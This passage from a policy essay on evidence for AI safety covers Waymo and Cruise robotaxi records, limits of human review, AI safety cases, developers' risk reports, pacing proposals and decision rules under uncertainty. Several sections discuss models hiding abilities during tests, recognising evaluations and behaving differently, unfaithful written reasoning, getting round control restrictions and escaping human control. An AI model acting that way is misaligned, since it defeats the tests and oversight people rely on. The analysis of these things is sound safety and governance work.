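These findings apply only to Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which is possible for every company that files reports. Its results are consistent with the falls in junction and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo found, but the method cannot show whether any other company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

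Waymo's mileage does not show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, although it is now close to RAND's 275 million miles. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla ran into stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count this one. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

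Average rates can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman argued in the same mailing-list thread that people care about negligent driving and about risk shifting from one group to another, even if total harm falls. Waymo's figures suggest that risk has not shifted to pedestrians, since injury crashes involving them fell by 93 per cent. But the figures do not cover every harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents that San Francisco reported in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

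### Small areas, gradual growth and the end of Cruise

Waymo limits each service to the locations, road types, weather and other conditions it has prepared for. Engineers call this set of conditions an operational design domain. The limits leave developers fewer hazards to consider, but the car must be able to detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions.

Waymo expands in stages. It first sends cars to a new city with a specialist on board, then lets them carry employees without a driver, and then admits the public. In Houston and Dallas, it took riders from a waiting list for about six months before opening to everyone in August 2026. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew about fourfold a year, from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, so each year's driving provided a substantial record for judging the next year's.

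Waymo uses simulations, tests and a safety case, not this record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The crash statistics come afterwards and show whether that process worked, but regulators cannot use them to judge whether they were right to allow the first driverless trip.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also had permission to carry passengers in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a safety measure, but here it made the harm worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi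 business in December 2024.

Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes, Uber's and Cruise's, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. The public may demand much more than an improvement on human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths to 320 would still be "a disaster" if driverless cars caused them. But Cruise's permit also let California act on one serious injury without waiting for a statistically significant number.

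### Which other uses resemble driving

Regulators could let driverless cars learn on public roads because a crash rarely kills more than a few people, and a city can recover from a bad one and take the cars off its streets. Crashes are also frequent enough to compare the cars with the long record of human driving. In the cities where Waymo operates, a serious injury occurs about once every 5 million miles of human driving, so regulators can soon tell whether a fleet driving millions of miles a week is safer. These conditions don't make an injury acceptable to the person hurt, but they allow society to correct its mistake.

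Even with self-driving cars, the harm stays small only if the cars fail separately. A faulty update or a cyberattack could affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. If the same fault had made them accelerate, nobody could have estimated the damage from the figures for ordinary crashes.

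AI that reads medical scans has much in common with driverless cars. Each mistake affects one patient, and hospitals can compare the AI's results with those of doctors, though a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. AI that approves loans is harder to monitor. A bank finds out which borrowers default but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it sees only one of the two kinds of mistake the AI can make. A public chatbot is harder still, because its developer may never hear about the harm it does, and an update can change its answers to millions of people overnight.

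The resemblance does not hold for the harms that most worry people who want proof before release. If an AI helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, the first failure could be the worst, and there is no human accident rate to compare it with. Staged release can still help with these systems if the early stages limit what the AI can reach, but developers cannot confine a model to an operating area if a thief can copy it or anyone can download it.

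### Human approval as a safeguard

Stanovsky and colleagues propose requiring a person to approve every high-risk decision by a deep learning system until there is a major technical advance. For low-risk uses, they would only require developers to say how the system can fail and warn users that nobody can fully prevent these failures. Applied strictly, the approval rule would ban driverless taxis, because nobody can approve each turn of the wheel. On present evidence, a ban would lead to more injuries in the cities where Waymo operates.

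When a person has time to decide, the value of requiring their approval depends on how many mistakes they catch. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of those mistakes reduces the rate to one in 10,000. To reach one in a million, the reviewer would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 mistakes while reviewing decisions that are mostly correct.

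Experiments suggest that reviewers fall far short of this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 46 per cent. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained in using AI scored 85 per cent on written cases when a chatbot's advice was sound, but 73 per cent when half of the cases came with faulty advice.

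In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination usually did better than either. A human reviewer is therefore most useful for the kinds of question that people find easy and models still get wrong, and there are fewer of these over time.

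Supervising a machine that is nearly always right is also tedious. IIHS warns that drivers who monitor partly automated cars tire of the task and trust the technology too much. The safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian was watching a video on her phone. Volume makes the problem worse. Bloomfield and Rushby describe military systems that identify 100 potential targets a day, where people once found 50 a year. Somebody must still approve each target, but with so many to consider, approval may be little more than a formality.

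Human approval deserves more confidence when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, enough time to use it, and no penalty for saying no. It also helps if she records her own judgement before she sees the AI's. An employer such as a hospital or bank could then measure how well she does by mixing known mistakes into her work, as airports do when they insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their security staff examine. By the 3/n rule, she would have to catch all 300 of 300 planted mistakes to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that she misses fewer than one in a hundred.

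## Safety cases and developers' own release decisions

Guards, tests and human reviewers can each make an AI system safer, but somebody still has to decide whether together they make it safe enough to release. In several British industries, including nuclear power, companies write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers now publish similar documents, but unlike reactor operators, they mostly judge for themselves whether the argument succeeds.

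### From the top claim to the evidence

Developers begin a safety case with a top claim, such as "this service will not cause a catastrophe in the next year". Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so they divide it into sub-claims, and divide those again until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results or a security audit. They must also explain why the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true. Without that argument, a reader cannot tell from the test results whether anything is missing.

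In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. Developers would first describe everything they plan to deploy, including the software and staff around the model. They would specify which outcomes count as catastrophes, such as an AI system developing weapons of mass destruction. They would also justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. Then they would divide the deployment into smaller parts and estimate how likely each is to cause one of those outcomes by itself. Finally, they would look for harm that several parts could cause together, since a company may run millions of copies of a model at once.

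The finished safety case should show that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period is below a limit. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example. They recommend lower limits for worse catastrophes and a new assessment before anyone extends the period.

### A short case for one misuse hazard

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot but worries that someone with basic laboratory training could use it to make a known biological weapon. The top claim in its safety case is that the model has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling such an attack within a year. These figures are invented.

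| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Few people will make a serious attempt | Police and intelligence records | 10 a year |
| An attempt rarely succeeds, even with the unrestricted model | Trials in which novices do harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help | 1 in 100 succeeds |
| Filters and account bans stop most attempts made through the service | Experts paid to get past them | 99 in 100 stopped |
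| Thieves will probably not obtain the model | Security audits and mock break-ins | 1 in 50 chance a year |

The argument joining these sub-claims is that an attacker must use either the developer's service or a stolen copy. Through the service, the expected number of attacks a year is 10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. A stolen copy has no filters, so if every attacker could get one, theft would add 1/50 × 10 × 1/100, or 2 in 1,000. The total of 3 in 1,000 is three times the limit, and even perfect filters would leave it at twice the limit. A developer that had spent its whole safety budget on filters would learn that it should have spent more on security.

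Some of the figures also have much better evidence behind them than others. The developer can support the figure for filters with 300 expert attempts that all fail, provided the experts are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. But nobody has a good estimate of how many people will try, and the risk is ten times higher if the number is 100 instead of 10.

### Four reasons to believe a model is safe

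If even the unrestricted model gave no useful help, it would not matter who stole it or got past the filters. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. They distinguish it from three others by comparing the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond:

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What could defeat the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The model gains the dangerous ability |
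| Control | The robber is in jail | The model or its users get round the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The model behaves differently outside the tests |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is safe | The AI adviser is mistaken or dishonest |

In an inability argument, a developer argues that its model isn't capable of causing serious harm. Testers can't safely ask the model to develop a weapon, so they set it harmless tasks that anyone developing a weapon would also have to be able to do. The model might fail these because the testers prompted it badly or because it is hiding what it can do, so they also train it on worked examples and see whether it still fails. It needs to fail by a wide margin, because other people may later build software around it that makes it more capable.

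The inability argument is the first of the four to fail as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model that could do half of the mental work in a large economy, measured by value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. Developers would then have to rely on control, which can work for more capable models, but only if the developer keeps the model secure and its testers find the ways around the restrictions before the model or its users do.

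A trustworthiness argument could in principle apply to a model of any ability, because it concerns what the model chooses to do. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in unfamiliar situations, and that the model is not waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably require fundamental research advances, and evidence that models can tell when they are being tested has since made the task look harder. A deference argument is for systems whose work people can no longer check. It relies on an AI adviser, and someone must first establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

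As models become more capable, developers' current safety arguments may stop working before the replacements they need are available. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. One of the three highest-ranked arguments relied on models reasoning in writing, but AISI has since found that this written reasoning is a less dependable guide to what models are doing.

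### Putting the system on trial

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved.

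An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 2011 that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that the people who assess them may not notice. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

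Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer write the safety case and a separate team of outside experts write a rival risk case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". The two sides would answer each other, partly in person, before a regulator or industry committee decided. The proposal is modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committee meetings, where outside experts debate the evidence, often in public, and then vote. Regulators could pay for the opposing team so that at least as much work went into finding faults as into defending the system. After release, auditors would keep checking whether the safety case still held, and the regulator would withdraw its approval if it didn't.

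In the biological weapon example, a rival team might point out that an attacker could divide the work among many accounts so that no single conversation looked dangerous. The developer would then have to show that its filters could detect this, or accept a higher estimate of the risk. But the rival team would need enough access to the model to run its own tests. Otherwise, it could only reinterpret evidence the developer had chosen to collect.

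### What developers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish test results for their main models and a framework that links dangerous abilities to safeguards. Some laws now require such frameworks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google's September 2025 version requires a safety case review before Google launches a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. It also requires one for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

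Anthropic has changed its framework the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that scheme with a substantially different one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now combines recommendations for the whole industry with a list of the company's own safety goals and regular risk reports. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

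Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case. In the part on misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, the company makes eight numbered claims and divides two of them into numbered sub-claims. One claim is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that its list of threats is sufficient, which is the claim a rival team would most want to attack. Anthropic also includes a review of the assessment written by its own AI, Claude. This is a small step towards deference to an AI adviser, which in this case belongs to the same family as the models it is assessing.

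A developer may use different arguments for closely related dangers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company relies on safeguards to address that danger, but its argument about new kinds of weapon is that the model cannot replace the rare experts such work requires. It holds this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

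Developers had already acted on such doubts in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. In July, OpenAI added similar protections when it released ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies treated uncertainty about a danger as a reason for precautions, which is how the burden of proof should work under the rule, but not as a reason to withhold the product.

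By June 2026 Anthropic had stopped describing the danger as uncertain in some fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "to cause serious damage". When a user raises certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, and initially only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies could use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the models the company released in November. Because these safeguards are partly separate from the model, someone who stole the model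 could run it without them, so the whole safety argument depends on nobody stealing the model.

### Weak links in a published argument

Bloomfield and Rushby see three main ways AI assurance could go wrong. Developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

They criticised the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for concentrating on malicious users of future systems. Imperfect AI could do serious damage without malicious users, for example if people came to rely on mediocre information and lost trust in institutions. Developers may also overlook ordinary failures in running a worldwide service, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of computers in July 2024.

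Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the most important and error-prone work is identifying the hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them all. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do much of this without knowing how other companies will use the model. American aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby also found that the AI frameworks they examined relied on weak tests and on adjustments to the model itself. They compared relying on such adjustments to "the fox guarding the henhouse". This criticism applies less to Anthropic's recent releases, which use separate filters, though the filters are AI models too.

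Even a well-organised safety argument may lack the numbers readers need to judge it. In its August risk report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four reasons, each of which makes this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each reason divides them by four. Four independent reasons then reduce the odds to 1 to 256. If a single mistake could account for all four, they count as one reason and the odds are 1 to 4. Readers therefore need to know how much the reasons overlap and what probability "very unlikely" means.

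When a developer writes the safety case for its own system, its employees are judging their own company's product. They know the system best, but their employer loses money if they conclude that it is unsafe. Outside review helps, though reviewers who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticize it too strongly.

The best defence of safety cases is that people can challenge a written argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call the assurance case "an instrument for wider challenge". One limitation Anthropic lists in its August assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so critics know which results to question. In the September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could see that the company's confidence had fallen because it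 had published the earlier rating. However, they cannot examine passages that Anthropic has withheld, and they have no power to stop a release if they find a serious flaw.

### Slowing down before the argument fails

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Westover (2026) objects to letting companies continue until auditors reject one of their safety cases. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a perfect test of whether a release was dangerous, Westover argues, would come too late to prevent theft of the model or the methods used to build it. Developers would also have less reason to run tests in which a model might misbehave.

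Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous systems. Westover also worries that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first. Until researchers develop better ways to assess risk, Westover recommends simpler limits, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

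Such limits are easier to enforce because a regulator can check a model's age without determining whether it is safe. But they apply equally to harmless and dangerous models, so deciding when to lift them still requires a safety assessment.

On the same day, 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and a higher standard of alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic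 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects focused on alignment and related problems. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

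Anthropic has held off training a model because its precautions were not yet good enough. That goes further than adding safeguards at release, although the company chose the standard and will decide when it has met it. One commenter on the forum post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

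Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Amodei has suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would add about two months.

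These forecasts estimate only how much later the capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could still be worthwhile if it prevented a theft. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

### A limit on capability

That day, OpenAI proposed its own approach in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call there for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

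Such a limit requires a measure of capability. A week earlier Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads N pieces of text, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next at step i. Its average loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>,

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions bring the number down. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

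In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning after pretraining that teaches them to solve science problems and write code. Companies could easily game the measure. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most worries Cohen and colleagues.

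Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the pattern would necessarily hold under a cap, since companies would then have strong reason to look for other ways to improve their models.

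Perplexity also doesn't measure harm. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had filters against weapons requests or good protection against theft. Companies could use a shared limit to decide when to stop and produce stronger evidence of safety, but they would still need to agree on how much evidence is enough.

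## Deciding when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

The rule limits the probability of an accident, but there is no accepted probability of an AI catastrophe to compare with that limit, which makes it harder to agree on how much evidence is enough. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and conclude that governments should not rely on any of them.

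Governments still have to choose between allowing AI and restricting it, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

### Setting the limit first

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be.

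A regulator setting a risk threshold must first define which harm counts. For deaths from biological attacks, it would have to choose a period, such as a year, and an area, probably the whole world. It would also have to decide whether to count only the risk that the model adds, and whether to measure this against a world without AI or one with rival models. If the baseline includes rival models, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

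The regulator must then choose an acceptable level of risk. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from another industry or country, and the levels differ enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British regulators of dangerous goods transport accept a probability of one in a million per year, while Swiss regulators of tunnels and fixed installations accept only one in 100 billion. Maritime regulators tried to calculate a level by taking the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation and applying it to shipping. But they estimated the benefits from company revenue, a method that would leave out much of the value of AI's scientific discoveries.

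Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. If ten groups a year make a serious attempt, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in a million. No trial with volunteers could detect such a small change. The company would instead have to identify the abilities that could push the risk over the limit, such as guiding a novice through a difficult laboratory step, and test for those. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly in this way.

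They advise against letting a risk threshold settle a decision by itself, because the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. A company that needs a low estimate also has an incentive to produce one. It could guard against this by asking different assessors to judge different steps of an attack. Crossing the threshold could trigger a report to the regulator or another round of tests instead of an automatic ban.

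Using a threshold this way requires somebody to state in advance how much risk is acceptable, even though the probability of catastrophe remains unknown. A company then cannot decide after seeing its results that they are good enough. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level.

### Choosing the best worst case

Another method, called maximin, uses no probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The payoffs below are invented.

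| Option | AI turns out safe | AI turns out catastrophic | A pandemic strikes that only advanced AI could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow AI now | +100 | −4,000 | +1,000 |
| Wait for proof of safety | +60 | 0 | −5,000 |

Leaving aside the last column for now, the worst outcome is −4,000 if AI is allowed and 0 if we wait, so the maximin rule favours waiting, and would do so even if safe AI were worth a million instead of 100. Someone willing to use probabilities would compare average payoffs instead, and would allow AI if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 per cent. With these payoffs, the median forecaster in the 2022 tournament would allow AI and the median AI expert would wait.

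Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that maximin suits AI because its future is uncertain and many experts think it could be catastrophic. He points out that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. He applies maximin only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", which excludes imaginary disasters but requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

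The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, some options could end in something intolerable, and gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little. The last condition is doubtful for AI, which could bring enormous gains in health and wealth.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argued in a 2020 article, *Maximin*, that the maximin rule is generally a bad one for regulators but can be attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so terrible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour preventing it. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones. In the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities at all. Sunstein added that even without probabilities, the choice is difficult if precaution is very expensive or gives up a chance of extraordinary benefits.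 Both the fourth situation and this caveat apply to AI.

The last column of the table shows why. Once the pandemic is included, waiting has the worse worst case, so maximin recommends allowing AI immediately. The precautionary principle has the same problem if it forbids anything that might cause serious harm, because delay might do so too. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years.

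This objection is much weaker against the modest form of the principle, under which lack of certainty is simply no reason to delay protective measures. Officials can still compare the dangers of acting and waiting. These dangers may also differ in whether people could recover from them. Survivors of a terrible pandemic could still develop AI later, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. A critic who claims that precaution forbids waiting as firmly as it forbids advanced AI would have to argue that waiting could also end in extinction.

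### Weighing the costs

Broughel would have regulators list many options, including doing nothing, and compare them in one or more of three ways. Cost-benefit analysis puts a monetary value on everything. Cost-effectiveness analysis looks for the cheapest way to reach an agreed goal. Risk-risk analysis compares the risks that a policy removes with those it creates. For example, a pause in AI development might restrain careful companies while hostile states and criminals caught up.

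Broughel acknowledges that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead when the harm is extinction, because even a tiny chance of saving humanity seems to justify almost any expense. This is the Pascal's mugging problem from the first section. Broughel responds by demanding evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed remedy would work.

It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a policy would work, because its value depends on how much it reduces the probability of disaster. Evidence about the danger is harder to provide, since nobody can regulate after human extinction. Broughel accepts strict precaution where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, but nobody can show whether loss of control over AI is "fairly likely".

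His standard does support action against some kinds of misuse. He would restrict access to software likely to give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. Anthropic has admitted that its model, without safeguards, could help people make known biological weapons, which makes the example much less hypothetical.

Broughel also argues that resilience, the ability to cope with harm and recover from it, should be the default rather than prevention. He considers eight scenarios, finds resilience better in four, and leaves the choice open in the other four. But in two of the scenarios where he favors resilience, there is no danger to prevent, and in the other two he assumes that prevention is infeasible, so the count gives little reason to prefer resilience.

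### When society cannot switch back

Cost-benefit reasoning can also favour delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be disastrous, some sectors will be unable to switch back. When every sector is equally suited to the new technology, their condition for switching can be written as

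Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη [Q<sub>O</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1) Q<sub>N</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, with N for the new technology and O for the old. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is what a trapped sector loses, which consists of the old output it has given up and the amount by which damage exceeds the new output, where δ is damage as a multiple of output. The g terms are growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

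Suppose the new technology produces 1.2 units where the old one produces 1, so the gain from switching is 0.2. Let μ be 10 per cent, λ 5 per cent and η one half. Damage is twice output, the discount rate is 6 per cent and the old technology grows at 1 per cent a year. If the new technology grows at 3 per cent, the right side is 0.15, which is below 0.2, so the sector should switch. If it grows at 5 per cent, the right side is 0.35 and the sector should wait. Faster progress is a reason for slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero and they should switch at once.

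Each year without a disaster lowers μ, which in this example falls from 10 to about 4 per cent over twenty years. Adoption should therefore start slowly and usually accelerate later. Companies will adopt the technology too soon if they bear only part of the damage.

The model needs a starting value for μ, so governments cannot use it to decide how long to wait when nobody knows the risk. But in the model, the sectors where a disaster would do the most damage should switch last whatever the value of μ. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that regulators who cannot set a separate tax for each sector can still improve matters by banning the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough.

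Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what happens if they learn only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if harmful, also does damage of 10. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, and full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can then abandon it, the expected value of adopting it fully is

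(1 − 10μ) + 0.9(1 − μ),

which is positive as long as μ is below about 17 per cent. For a single period the limit would be 10 per cent, so the chance to learn justifies taking more risk. If society cannot abandon AI, full adoption is best only when μ is below about 5.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, society should begin with half.

Both models favour more caution when adoption is irreversible. Gans's assumption is often realistic for ordinary harms from chatbots, because many faults appear only when millions of people use the product. But the assumption gives no reason to hurry if the first sign of danger could be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to act on what was learned. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use what they learn to decide whether to release or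 withdraw the system. However, a trial cannot show whether the system is safe if it behaves well only because it recognises the trial.

### Coercion based on a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of existential risk estimates in public policy. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from publishing their models openly owes them a better explanation than that experts guessed the risk was 3 per cent.

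Insurers can justify a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the chance from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory, so forecasters can offer only personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of this risk ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

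A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions cannot show whether they exaggerate very rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. It would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster scored better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make them.

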